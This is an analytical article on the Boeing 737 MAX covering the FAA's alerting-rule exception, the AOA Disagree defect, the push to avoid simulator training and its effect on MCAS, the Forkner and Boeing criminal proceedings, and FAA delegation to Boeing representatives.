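An FAA safety engineer familiar with the request told The Seattle Times that the 737's display system was old technology, nowhere near the state of the art, but thought it fair to ask why the FAA should force a hugely disruptive change for no big increase in safety. Carriker said that fitting EICAS would be challenging because "there aren't enough sensors on the 737". So the work probably would have been difficult, even if Boeing's $10 billion figure was inflated.

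### What the MAX had to meet

The FAA excused the MAX from only part of section 25.1322. The type certificate data sheet did not clearly state which paragraphs applied, so the Joint Authorities Technical Review had to do considerable research to find out. The right-hand column below follows the panel's list of applicable paragraphs and marks those missing from it as "excepted."

| Paragraph | Requirement | 737 MAX |
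|---|---|---|
| (a) | Alerts identify the problem, help pilots choose a response and stay intelligible when several sound together | Met, 2010 version |
| (b)(1) | Warnings for conditions needing immediate action | Met, 2010 version |
| (b)(2) | Cautions for conditions needing later action | Met through an additional condition equivalent to the 1977 rule |
| (b)(3) | Advisories for conditions that may need later action | Excepted |
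| (c)(1) | Priorities within each category | Met, 2010 version |
| (c)(2) | Cues through at least two senses | Excepted |
| (c)(3) | Pilots can acknowledge and silence the cues, unless the rules require them to be continuous | Met through an additional condition |
| (d) | No unnecessary alerts, and a means to silence false ones that interfere with flying | Excepted |
| (e), (f) | Use of colours | Met, 2010 version |

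Paragraph (d) has two parts, so the table leaves out four clauses. The Seattle Times also counted four clauses that the FAA struck out.

The MAX was found to comply with paragraph (a), which requires that pilots can readily understand their alerts even when many go off at once. That finding is hard to reconcile with the two fatal flights. In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) criticized Boeing because its testing had not accounted for the number of warnings those crews received. The finding of compliance therefore depended on which situations Boeing had tested.

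### The AOA Disagree alert

The exception did not cover a message called AOA Disagree, which Boeing was supposed to provide on every MAX. The aircraft has one angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose. If their readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, the message should appear on the pilots' displays. Boeing had made it standard on the NG in 2006 after a customer asked for it. A separate dial showing the angle of attack was optional, and fewer than 20 percent of the MAXs delivered before the first crash had one.

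A fix for a different fault disabled the message on aircraft without the optional dial. In November 2014 Boeing told its software supplier, Rockwell Collins, that the message should not depend on the dial, and Collins delivered software that worked that way. In May 2015 Boeing reported that the message could appear when one side had no valid sensor reading to compare. Collins fixed this by having the software check that the dial was on display before showing the message. Boeing retested the software, confirmed that the reported fault was gone and closed the matter on 29 July 2015.

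Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX. An internal review concluded that the missing message did not make the aircraft unsafe, and Boeing postponed the fix until 2020, when it expected the larger MAX 10 to enter service. One of its authorized representatives agreed. In October an employee argued for a bulletin to let pilots "know what they may be missing". A colleague preferred a routine notice to airlines, which Boeing drafted but never sent. In August 2018 Boeing gave Lion Air a pilots' manual that described the message as if it worked.

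Boeing told the FAA about the missing AOA Disagree message only after the Lion Air crash, when airlines were already flying about 200 MAXs without it. On 6 November 2018 Boeing issued a bulletin that listed the message among the signs of a bad sensor reading, but noted that it appeared only on aircraft with the optional dial. Boeing published a fuller explanation in May 2019, after news reports, and blamed the supplier's software. The supplier had written the faulty check, but Boeing had tested and accepted it. In October 2019 Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the House committee that the company had made a mistake.

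After the first crash, a Boeing safety board and an FAA review board each decided that the missing message was not a safety problem. Boeing argued that the message gave supplementary information and did not call for any specific action. The FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, pointed out that every MAX still legally had to have the message in working order because it was part of the approved design.

Indonesian investigators gave the missing message more weight, finding that its absence deprived the crew of valid information and significantly reduced their situational awareness. Their case is strongest for the flight before the crash. On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar fitted a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees off, more than twice the threshold for the message. The crew that flew the aircraft to Jakarta that day got several other alerts and landed safely. An AOA Disagree message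 would have given them a specific fault to report and pointed maintenance staff toward the newly replaced sensor, though it is uncertain whether the staff would then have kept the aircraft on the ground.

### Would a modern system have helped the crews?

On both accident flights, a false angle-of-attack reading set off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots had no way to stop it. The Ethiopian crew also heard repeated "don't sink" warnings and a loud clacker signaling excessive speed, and saw lights indicating that their speed and altitude readings were unreliable.

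MITRE's analysts made the strongest claim, calling the exception "a critical link" in the chain of events that led to the accidents. They thought the alerts had confused and distracted both crews without helping them understand why the nose kept dropping. The NTSB said more generally that several simultaneous alerts add to pilots' workload and make it harder to pick the right procedure. Some experts quoted by The Seattle Times also believed EICAS could have reduced the confusion.

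Boeing disagreed that the 737 needed changing. In May 2022 its chief aerospace safety officer, Mike Delaney, said, "I personally have no belief that there's any value in changing the 737." Al Madar, who was leading changes to how Boeing managed safety, warned that pilots moving between MAXs with different warning systems would face a new risk. At the time, Boeing needed Congress to exempt the MAX 10 from the alerting rule, which is a reason to discount both men's confidence. But Madar's concern is real, and Boeing had raised it with the FAA a decade earlier.

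A way to silence the stick shaker would almost certainly have helped the crews by removing a loud, false distraction. The benefit of EICAS is less clear, because it might have shown misleading messages based on the same false sensor reading. Even with a perfect display, the crews would have had to recognize that MCAS was moving the stabilizer and cut power to its motor. A compliant cockpit would probably have improved their chances, but nobody can calculate by how much.

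MITRE also made an indirect argument, which may be the better one. If the FAA had insisted on new alerts, pilots would have needed simulator training anyway, so Boeing would have had little reason to play down MCAS to avoid it. Closer scrutiny of MCAS might then have exposed a weakness, which is that it acted on the readings of only one of the two angle-of-attack sensors. The training requirement is plausible, because Boeing had predicted a significant training impact in a presentation. The claim about scrutiny is more speculative, because engineers can examine a system closely and still miss a flaw.

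### The waiver and the 2029 deadline

In 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which, starting two years later, barred the FAA from approving any airliner without modern alerts. Lawmakers expected the FAA to have certified every MAX model by then, but it had not finished certifying the smallest, the MAX 7, or the largest, the MAX 10. In March 2022 Ewbank and Joe Jacobsen, a former FAA safety engineer, gave a Senate committee a compromise design that they said would meet the rule without going as far as EICAS. Boeing would still have had to spend heavily to design, test and certify it.

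According to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*, Congress waived the deadline for both models in December 2022 on the condition that Boeing fit every MAX with two safety improvements it was developing for the MAX 10. One, an "enhanced" angle-of-attack system, adds a third, synthetic measure of the angle to the readings from the two sensors. With only two readings, a disagreement shows that one is wrong but not which one. The other improvement lets pilots shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. Boeing had added both at the insistence of the European and Canadian regulators. They bring the MAX closer to full compliance with section 25.1322 but do not achieve it.

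The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), a Federal Register notice of 15 December, sets out two deadlines, both counted from the MAX 10's approval. After one year, the FAA may not issue an airworthiness certificate, the document that clears an individual aircraft to fly, to any newly built MAX without the safety enhancements. After three years, nobody may operate a MAX without them. The FAA committed to evaluating the changes on the MAX 10 and then on the other models, checking that Boeing sends airlines the instructions in time, and monitoring the retrofit of aircraft registered in the United States.

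Boeing has to pay for the improvements. In *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, a notice issued the same day, the FAA told airlines to expect instructions for installing new hardware, including a new cockpit panel, once it had approved the MAX 10.

The FAA approved the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reports that new MAXs must therefore have the improvements from October 2027, and that MAXs already in service must have them by October 2029. The second deadline falls more than fifteen years after the FAA accepted that changing the 737's alerts was impractical.

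Congress also ended the exception Boeing had used, at least for later designs. The FAA cannot approve a new or changed airliner without a modern alerting system if the manufacturer applied on or after 27 December 2020. The retrofit covers only the MAX. Until October 2029, pilots may move between MAXs with and without the new controls, and the law does not require Boeing to add the new controls to the NG.

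## How the aim of avoiding simulator training shaped MCAS

Boeing argued against new cockpit alerts partly because of the cost of retraining pilots, and the same concern affected decisions across the MAX program. Boeing wanted the FAA to require no more than Level B training, which needs no simulator, for pilots moving from the 737 NG to the MAX. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in 2020 that this "was a design objective".

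Most of the evidence comes from emails, instant messages and slides that Boeing gave the committee. Those that record a decision several people agreed on are much stronger evidence than those in which one employee boasts to a colleague.

### What Level B was worth

In January 2020 there were only 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world. Southwest had three for nearly 10,000 pilots, and American had one for 4,200. If each pair of pilots trained for four hours, American would have needed almost a year of round-the-clock sessions. Keith Leverkuhn, who managed the MAX program, told the committee that losing Level B would have delayed airlines in putting the aircraft into service, and that the "larger impact" would have been compensating the airlines.

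In December 2011, six months before it applied to certify the MAX, Boeing signed a contract with Southwest, the first US customer. Boeing would pay $1 million for each MAX it delivered if, for any reason, Southwest's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. If the FAA required a simulator or more than ten hours of training, Boeing would also reimburse Southwest's direct training costs beyond the first ten hours.

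The committee calculated that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million, which is probably too high. The figure appears to include 34 aircraft in Southwest's fleet, 246 on firm order and 115 that Southwest only had an option to buy. Without the options, it would be $280 million. The committee also assumed that a simulator requirement would have triggered the payment of $1 million per aircraft, which depended on whether pilots could switch between the two versions. Pilots can often switch freely after a simulator session, so Boeing might have owed only the training costs.

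Teal and Leverkuhn said they took no part in negotiating the contract and knew little about it. The contract therefore shows what Level B was worth to the company, but it doesn't show that the engineers working on MCAS had the penalty in mind.

They did know what Boeing was telling its customers. In March 2014, Boeing promised Ethiopian Airlines in a slide that training would be "limited to Level B", with a small note that this was pending certification. That month a senior employee objected to some proposed new alerts because "we told all our customers MAX will only require up to Level B training". In July Boeing announced in a press release, with no caveat, that NG pilots would not need a simulator course. The claim was unusual enough that in April 2015 an official at Rockwell Collins, a Boeing supplier, asked the FAA whether it had agreed to this. It had not, and it did not decide for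 another sixteen months.

Teal and Leverkuhn said the aim was safety, not money. Leverkuhn said a pilot might fly an NG from Houston to Kansas City and then a MAX to Detroit, and should not have to keep remembering which one he was in. This is a good reason to make the two aircraft handle alike, but a weaker reason to limit training on the parts that differ. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who studies how people work with automation, told the committee that pilots should have practised with MCAS, including its failures, in a simulator or something similar.

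### Describing MCAS as an addition to speed trim

On 4 May 2013 Teal sent senior engineers a list of 14 unresolved risks. One was keeping the training to 16 hours or less at Level B, and he named two threats to that goal: the alerting rule, and a change to the autopilot that the addition of MCAS had made necessary. In his interview seven years later, Teal said he did not recall MCAS ever being a concern for Level B. The email undermines that recollection, but less directly than the committee suggests, because the MCAS-related threat he named was a side effect on how the autopilot controlled roll. He did not mention what pilots would need to know about MCAS itself.

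A group of less senior employees took up that question later in the month. In a company tracking database on 21 May, they complained that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", because it meant changing manuals and training. They proposed looking into dropping the name MCAS and treating the function as "revised speed trim". Speed trim was an older function that also moved the stabilizer automatically.

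One of the group emailed the minutes of the discussion on 7 June. According to the minutes, emphasizing that MCAS was a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". The group therefore decided to keep using the name MCAS inside Boeing but to describe the function to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. It would also check that a presentation to the European regulator matched this description. A Boeing authorized representative approved the plan.

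Boeing told the committee in September 2020 that the team had in fact decided to keep the name. It added that its employees had told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS repeatedly, and had called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators. The description was also not false, since the FAA's advisory board later classed MCAS the same way. But the minutes are good evidence of motive, because the employees wrote that they preferred that description to avoid extra work on certification and training. No senior manager attended the meeting, and Teal said he was unaware of it.

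It is harder to say how much Boeing's description of MCAS affected the FAA's review. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions, and that FAA engineers therefore did not examine it in detail. The FAA wrote 88 issue papers on the MAX, which it uses to work through points that need special attention, and none was about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review attributed much of this to fragmented communication, which would have been a problem whatever Boeing called the function.

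The label could also mislead pilots. Indonesian investigators noted that a crew that had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for speed trim, although MCAS moves the stabilizer faster.

### Other features that put Level B at risk

Boeing's training staff worried most about the Roll Command Alerting System (RCAS), not MCAS. RCAS announces which way to roll, and is the kind of alert Boeing designed after the Aeroflot-Nord crash. In November 2015 Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, wrote that failing to get Level B for RCAS would be "a planet-killer for the MAX". He wanted to "push back very hard" against the FAA and expected to need support from the top of the company.

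Forkner led the technical pilots, who wrote the manuals and dealt with the FAA on training. In December 2014 he had told a colleague that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame would fall "squarely on my shoulders". In an exchange that July, while drafting pilot checklists, he recommended "the path with the least risk to Level B", which meant presenting a trim technique as basic and intuitive. His colleague feared that younger pilots used to automation would not find it intuitive. Forkner replied, "Probably true, but it's the box we're painted into."

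His opponents were the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group in Seattle, which ran the board that sets training levels. In May 2015 its manager sent FAA headquarters a memo listing six systems on the MAX that might require more than Level B, including RCAS, the electrically signalled spoilers and the new cockpit displays. The group thought pilots would need a full flight simulator to learn one of the six, direct lift control, which uses the spoilers to adjust lift. The manager also complained that Boeing had argued for three years that it could not meet the latest certification rules because of the effect on pilot training.

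MCAS was not among the six. At that stage it was a limited function that worked only at high speed, and Boeing had described it as an extension of something the group already knew.

The FAA eventually accepted that Boeing had addressed its concerns about all six features and required no simulator training for any of them. Although Boeing aimed to avoid simulator training, it still fitted these features and argued about whether they required it.

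Synthetic airspeed is the better example of a feature that Boeing left out. It estimates an aircraft's speed from other measurements, which gives the crew a check on the usual sensors. Emails from February 2013 show that Boeing staff discussed adding it. The committee found that the no-simulator directive was one reason Boeing left it out, but also blamed cost and the production schedule. It is therefore unclear whether Boeing would have added synthetic airspeed if it had not been trying to avoid simulator training.

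### Removing MCAS from the manual

Boeing originally planned to tell pilots about MCAS. In July 2014 Forkner and a colleague gave Southwest a 75-page presentation on training. Two of the slides explained what MCAS did and when it would operate. So at least one airline knew about MCAS, but the slides described the early version, and the information did not reach Southwest's pilots.

On the morning of 30 March 2016, MAX managers approved a redesign that let MCAS work at low speeds and move the stabilizer up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. At 11:16 that morning, Forkner emailed an official in the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group to ask whether Boeing could take MCAS out of the crew operations manual and the training material. He wrote that it was "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that pilots would not notice it, and that it worked only "WAY outside of the normal operating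 envelope". The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed.

The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew that morning what the managers had approved, although the timing looks incriminating. Leverkuhn said he was unaware of the request to the FAA, and Teal said he did not recall it. Both thought someone should have told Forkner about the redesign, but neither was certain that anyone had. The email proves that the FAA agreed to the deletion based on an outdated description, but not that Forkner meant to deceive anyone.

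In November, in instant messages that became public in 2019, Forkner told a colleague that MCAS was now active at low speed and was "running rampant" in the simulator. He added that he had therefore "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The word "unknowingly" supports the view that he did not mean to mislead the FAA in March. But on 17 January 2017 he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from another document, the table of differences between the NG and the MAX. This second request is more serious, because by then he had some reason to think that his earlier description was wrong.

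Muilenburg, the chief executive, later explained the omission by saying that a manual should give pilots what they need to fly the aircraft, not every detail of its systems. That principle is reasonable, but his explanation fits badly with the 2013 minutes, in which employees were thinking about costs. It also fits badly with Boeing's own analysis of a false MCAS activation. Boeing rated the failure as hazardous, one step below the worst rating, catastrophic, because it assumed pilots were trained to recognize a runaway stabilizer, meaning one that keeps moving when they have not commanded it to. The 737's pilots did have that training, but nobody had told them that MCAS could cause a runaway stabilizer.

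On 30 January 2019, three months after Lion Air flight 610, the first of the two crashes, Boeing wrote to the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manuals were still valid. It did not concede until that October, when John Hamilton, its chief engineer for commercial aircraft, told Congress that pilots wanted more information and that Boeing would add it.

### The training board's decision

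On 17 August 2016, after the Flight Standardization Board's tests, the FAA told Boeing that it had provisionally decided on Level B training. Forkner had emailed the news to 40 colleagues the day before. One asked whether a pilot could be away from the NG for 30 years and still "jump into a MAX", and Forkner confirmed that the regulators required no formal checks. Boeing gave the technical pilots an award for their part in the result. The FAA later estimated that a pilot could complete the Level B course in about two hours.

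The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group did not learn until after the Lion Air crash that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. Other parts of the FAA could have told it. Boeing says it repeatedly informed the FAA that MCAS now worked at low speed, and that FAA staff observed the new version during certification flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA involve the group more in certification, where such information was available. So the board decided on pilot training without knowing about the change, partly because Boeing's technical pilots did not report it and partly because one FAA office did not tell another.

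The committee suggests that knowing about the redesign "may have altered" the evaluators' assessment. They probably would have kept MCAS in the manual, since the FAA official had agreed to delete it on the understanding that pilots would almost never encounter it. It is less certain that they would have insisted on simulator training, because in 2015 they had wanted it for direct lift control and given way.

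### Airlines that asked for simulator sessions

The FAA's decision set the minimum training for US airlines, but foreign regulators could require more, and any airline could choose to exceed the minimum. In March 2017, after an airline asked about training costs, Forkner told a sales director that there would be no simulator requirement of any kind. "Boeing will not allow that to happen," he wrote, promising to go "face to face" with any regulator who tried to impose one.

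In June one airline considered giving its pilots a three-hour simulator session. Forkner replied that he saw "absolutely no reason" for it. Once the engines were running, he said, the only difference in procedure was that the MAX's landing gear handle had no "off" position. He also warned that a simulator requirement would burden the airline, which dropped the idea. In an instant message on 5 June he complained that Lion Air might need a simulator to fly the MAX, perhaps "because of their own stupidity". Boeing blacked out the airline's name in the emails that the committee released, but the dates make it very likely that the airline was Lion Air.

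That December Forkner told a colleague that he had made another foreign airline "feel stupid" for wanting extra training and was saving Boeing "a sick amount" of money. His boast is poor evidence of the amount. The emails to the airline are more reliable, because in them he was stating Boeing's position to a customer. Teal and Leverkuhn said they knew nothing of these exchanges at the time, and Forkner did not report to either. The committee found no written instruction to put pressure on airlines, but it argues that management's message was implied. That is plausible, since Boeing had given an award for winning Level B, and an airline that chose simulator training would have undercut Boeing's sales pitch.

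A simulator session might have saved Lion Air's pilots, but an ordinary one in 2017 would probably not have included a false MCAS activation. The airline's instructors would have been working from manuals that did not mention the system, so they would have known to practise for it only if Boeing had told them. Simulators were also scarce. TRU, which supplied Boeing's own training centres, did not announce its first MAX simulator until November 2017, and by February 2018 Boeing staff had logged 180 faults with the one near London's Gatwick airport.

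### Boeing reverses its position

On 7 January 2020, while the MAX was grounded worldwide, Boeing recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot before the aircraft returned to service. The New York Times reported that in recent simulator tests, pilots had not used the right procedures in emergencies. Two days later Boeing apologized for the internal messages, which Congress was about to publish in bulk. Bloomberg reported that Boeing later put three of Forkner's former colleagues on leave.

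When the FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, it required pilots to complete a ground course covering MCAS and a session in a full flight simulator before flying the MAX. The simulator exercises included an MCAS activation, a runaway stabilizer that pilots had to correct with the hand-turned trim wheels, and a false high angle-of-attack reading during takeoff. By then Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and to activate only once per event, so pilots were training for a much milder system than the one in the crashes.

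The committee called Boeing's reversal an admission that its earlier assumptions about training were inadequate. That is fair, but training was not necessarily the main fault. Christopher Hart wrote in his covering letter for the Joint Authorities Technical Review that designers should remove hazards where they can and rely on pilots as little as possible. By that standard, the original MCAS needed better training, but changing its design was the higher priority.

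### The criminal case

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA. The charge concerned what Boeing's technical pilots had told the Aircraft Evaluation Group, whose report set the training. It did not concern the design of MCAS. In a deferred prosecution agreement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the group about the expansion of MCAS. Under such an agreement, prosecutors drop the charge if the company keeps certain promises for a set period. Boeing also agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. The prosecutors stated that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior management had not facilitated it.

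In October 2021 a grand jury indicted Forkner, the only person the Justice Department prosecuted over the MAX. At trial he faced four counts of wire fraud. Prosecutors argued that he had cheated Boeing's airline customers by misleading the FAA about MCAS. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him how much MCAS had changed and that he was a scapegoat. On 23 March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him on all four counts.

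The acquittal means that prosecutors did not prove those counts beyond reasonable doubt. It does not establish that the evaluators were properly informed, and there is strong evidence that they were not. It also did not cancel Boeing's admission, which was part of a separate agreement on a different charge. The result is still awkward, because Boeing had accepted criminal responsibility for the acts of two employees, and a jury then cleared one of them of fraud while prosecutors never charged the other.

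Two explanations fit the verdict. Forkner may have known enough by January 2017 to correct what he had told the FAA, and kept quiet to protect Level B. In that case he bears much of the blame, even if the jury could not be sure of it. Or he may not have understood the redesign well enough to know how badly his description misled the FAA. In that case the main failure was Boeing's, because it approved a major change without making sure that the person dealing with the training evaluators knew about it. The documents support parts of both explanations. Even if the first is right, Forkner did not set the Level B goal, promise it to customers or sign the contract with Southwest, so the company's share of the blame does not depend on his state of mind.

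The families of the dead tried to reopen the Justice Department's agreement with Boeing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), by their lawyer Paul Cassell, sets out their argument that if Boeing had been honest with the FAA, pilots would have received training that would have prevented both crashes. In October 2022 the trial judge, Reed O'Connor, ruled that the passengers and crew were legally victims of Boeing's crime and that the department had violated the families' rights by failing to consult them. But no jury tested the claim about training, which holds only if the FAA would have required simulator sessions and those sessions would have covered the failure behind the crashes.

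On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's term ended, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. In May the department found that Boeing had breached the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the original charge, but O'Connor rejected the deal and sent the two sides back to negotiate, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

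After the change of administration, prosecutors dropped their demand for a guilty plea. The new deal, reached in May 2025, required Boeing to pay or invest about $1.1 billion. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the breakdown:

- $444.5 million for the victims' families, divided evenly per victim, which comes to about $1.28 million each
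- $243.6 million as a fine
- $455 million for Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programs

The largest item, then, was money Boeing would spend on itself. Prosecutors defended the deal on the grounds that a jury might acquit the company, which would then escape further punishment. Forkner's acquittal made that risk plausible, though Boeing had already admitted the central facts. At an appeal hearing in February 2026, Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 families supported the deal and dozens more did not oppose it (Yamat, *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court to revive*). Thirty-one families asked the court to revive the case.

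eTurboNews' *Families of Boeing 737 MAX Crash Victims File Emergency Appeal* reports that O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", but that he had no authority to block it just because he disagreed. On 31 March 2026 a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in New Orleans unanimously upheld the dismissal. It held that the law on victims' rights does not give victims an unlimited right to appeal when prosecutors drop a case. The ruling left Boeing without a conviction over the MAX or a trial at which its managers and engineers might have had to testify about who knew of the redesign and who was supposed to tell the FAA's training evaluators.

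## Boeing employees acting for the FAA

Boeing employees authorized to represent the FAA did much of the work of checking the MAX against FAA rules. One of these representatives approved the 2013 plan for describing MCAS, and another agreed in 2017 to the delay in repairing the AOA Disagree message. The FAA calls this arrangement delegation and has relied on it for more than 50 years. Regulators in other countries also delegate.

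### How delegation works

A manufacturer has to show that its design meets the rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. The FAA can delegate the second task to someone outside the agency under section 44702(d) of Title 49 of the US Code, which lets it authorize a qualified private person to do the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate, and to issue the certificate. The FAA can withdraw a delegation whenever it sees fit, and it remains responsible for the safety of the design.

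Under the older system, the FAA appointed engineers one by one as "designated engineering representatives". Some worked for the manufacturer and others were independent consultants. Each had a regular contact at the FAA who supervised the work. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program, which took four years to introduce fully. Under an ODA, the FAA designates a company, which forms a unit of its own people to make findings for the FAA.

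A company with enough experience can choose the members of its unit with little FAA involvement. Boeing had that experience, so it appointed its own representatives, about 1,500 people whom it also paid and supervised. The FAA could remove representatives for poor work, but it rarely did. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a case from the older system in which the FAA began to worry about an engineer's work in 1997 but did not end his appointment until January 2001.

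Under the ODA program, representatives also had less direct contact with the FAA. FAA specialists had been answering many of their questions, and the agency wanted fewer, so Boeing managers and advisers began collecting the questions and passing them on. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that representatives could approach the FAA directly only on technical matters, to understand an FAA method of showing compliance, and that this made it harder for them to raise concerns. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone. This is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with the change in who appointed the representatives.

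The FAA meant to delegate approval of well-understood, low-risk designs and to handle anything novel or safety-critical itself. It also makes the final decision on the type certificate. Even so, four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general. Approving an airliner involves many routine findings, so a high share is not alarming on its own, but it becomes a problem if the FAA mistakes a dangerous item for a routine one.

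### The figures for the MAX

The FAA's Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office in Seattle supervised Boeing's unit. The inspector general's June 2020 report and the Joint Authorities Technical Review give slightly different figures for the office and the work it delegated.

| | Joint Authorities Technical Review | Inspector general |
|---|---|---|
| FAA staff in the office | 45 | 42 |
| Engineers among them | 24, of whom 6 were senior | 23 |
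| Boeing representatives | 1,500 | About 1,500 |
| Share delegated at the start | About 40 percent of certification plans | 28 of 87 items (32 percent), in 2013 |
| Share delegated near the end | Higher, but no figure | 79 of 91 items (87 percent), by November 2016 |

There were more than 60 representatives for each FAA engineer. That ratio alone is weak evidence of poor oversight, because delegation is meant to let a few people supervise many. But the engineers also had their own certification work. The office covered five Boeing airliner families with two technical staff for each, some of them new and with little certification experience. The panel also worried that engineers who had delegated work might no longer know enough about it to judge whether Boeing had done it properly.

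The rise from about a third to nearly nine-tenths matters more because a certification plan sets out how the manufacturer will show that it meets the rules. Whoever accepts the plan therefore helps decide what will count as evidence. The panel did not think this kind of delegation was widespread at the FAA, though it had not studied other companies' units exhaustively.

The FAA has a reasonable case for delegating more as a program goes on, because once it has settled the difficult questions about a system, the remaining work may be fairly routine. This only holds if the manufacturer then leaves the system unchanged or tells the FAA about any changes.

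### How the FAA came to delegate MCAS

The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents that covered MCAS, then delegated it to Boeing. MCAS had not received close attention because Boeing had described it as a change to speed trim.

When Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016, it did not update the certification plans or notify the oversight office, according to the House committee. Like the training evaluators, the office learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash, although FAA test pilots in Seattle had taken part in tests of the new version. The committee partly blames the fact that the FAA had no central authority overseeing the whole certification.

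The FAA's first detailed review of MCAS began in January 2019, three months after that crash. The reviewers found that an independent reader could not have evaluated Boeing's safety assessment without further information, or understood from it how MCAS was linked to other systems. Their draft, dated 8 February, still concluded that Boeing had complied with FAA regulations. The FAA never finished the draft, and told the inspector general that the second crash had overtaken it.

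The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that FAA specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded a formal paper on it. Writing that paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators. This seems right for the specialists the panel had in mind, but the test pilots had seen the redesigned version working, and there is no sign they recognized the danger. Keeping the review of MCAS at the FAA would have improved the odds of catching the flaw, but how much depends on who would have reviewed it.

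### Problems that representatives did not report

The House committee found several occasions on which Boeing's representatives knew of a problem with the MAX and did not tell the FAA. Three of these concerned MCAS, and another concerned the AOA Disagree message.

The most serious case began with a simulator test early in the program. MCAS activated when it should not have, and a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond. The pilot considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would react in about four seconds. Several Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test between 2015 and 2018, but none told the agency, because no rule specifically required them to. One slow reaction is limited evidence, but a Boeing test pilot was likely to be better prepared than the average airline pilot, so the result should have prompted more tests.

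During a test flight in June 2016, another Boeing pilot had trouble trimming the aircraft because MCAS kept activating. A representative asked whether airline pilots could counteract it. Boeing investigated, decided there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. On another occasion, a representative asked how a false angle-of-attack reading would affect MCAS, a failure very close to the one in both crashes. His colleagues largely dismissed the question.

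The representatives had noticed the right things, but they took their questions to colleagues at Boeing and accepted the answers they got. FAA engineers might have accepted the same answers, but they had no delivery schedule to meet.

One representative had already complained about the system in a February 2016 email, saying that some Boeing groups sent the FAA detailed test plans while others sent no detail at all. The representative had no confidence that the FAA understood what it was accepting, or that representatives were "doing the right thing" when they agreed to changes, and called this a "crisis in confidence".

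### The 2016 survey on undue pressure

In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing asked the employees who acted for the FAA about undue pressure. More than 520 took part, roughly a third of the 1,500 that investigators counted in the unit a few years later. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee.

- 39 percent perceived potential undue pressure, and four-fifths of these had met it more than once.
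- 29 percent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.
- 97 percent understood how to report it, according to Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg.

The committee describes the first figure inconsistently, writing in one place that 39 percent "perceived potential" undue pressure and in another that they had "experienced" it. The difference matters because a representative might report potential pressure after an awkward conversation in which nobody asked for anything improper. The committee also gives no separate figure for people working on the MAX. Those who had felt pressure may also have been more likely to answer.

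Even on the milder wording, about 200 people whose job was to represent the FAA thought Boeing might be pressuring them. The causes they gave included a heavy workload, the schedule, and having to act both as an FAA representative and as one of Boeing's technical experts. These are ordinary features of the job, so most of them would have remained even if Boeing had disciplined every bullying manager.

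At a hearing in October 2019, Muilenburg was asked about the 39 percent but emphasized the 97 percent instead. John Hamilton, the chief engineer, said that Boeing regularly trained managers in how to treat representatives, and that the FAA had audited Boeing's response and agreed with it. Michael Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

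The FAA had its own evidence of the problem. In December 2015, Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle enforcement cases across several aircraft programs. Under the agreement, the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA unit could no longer advocate for the company. In November 2018, soon after the Lion Air crash but for unrelated reasons, the FAA opened a formal action over undue pressure on members of the unit. Boeing asked for three extensions before it replied. The FAA rejected the reply and sent Boeing two more letters of investigation on the subject, in June 2019 and March 2020.

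### Was it regulatory capture?

Christopher Hart wrote that the recommendations of the Joint Authorities Technical Review "do not address the desirability of the ODA concept in general". The panel criticized how the FAA had used delegation on the MAX. It wanted the FAA to be more directly involved in safety-critical work and to check that representatives could speak to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

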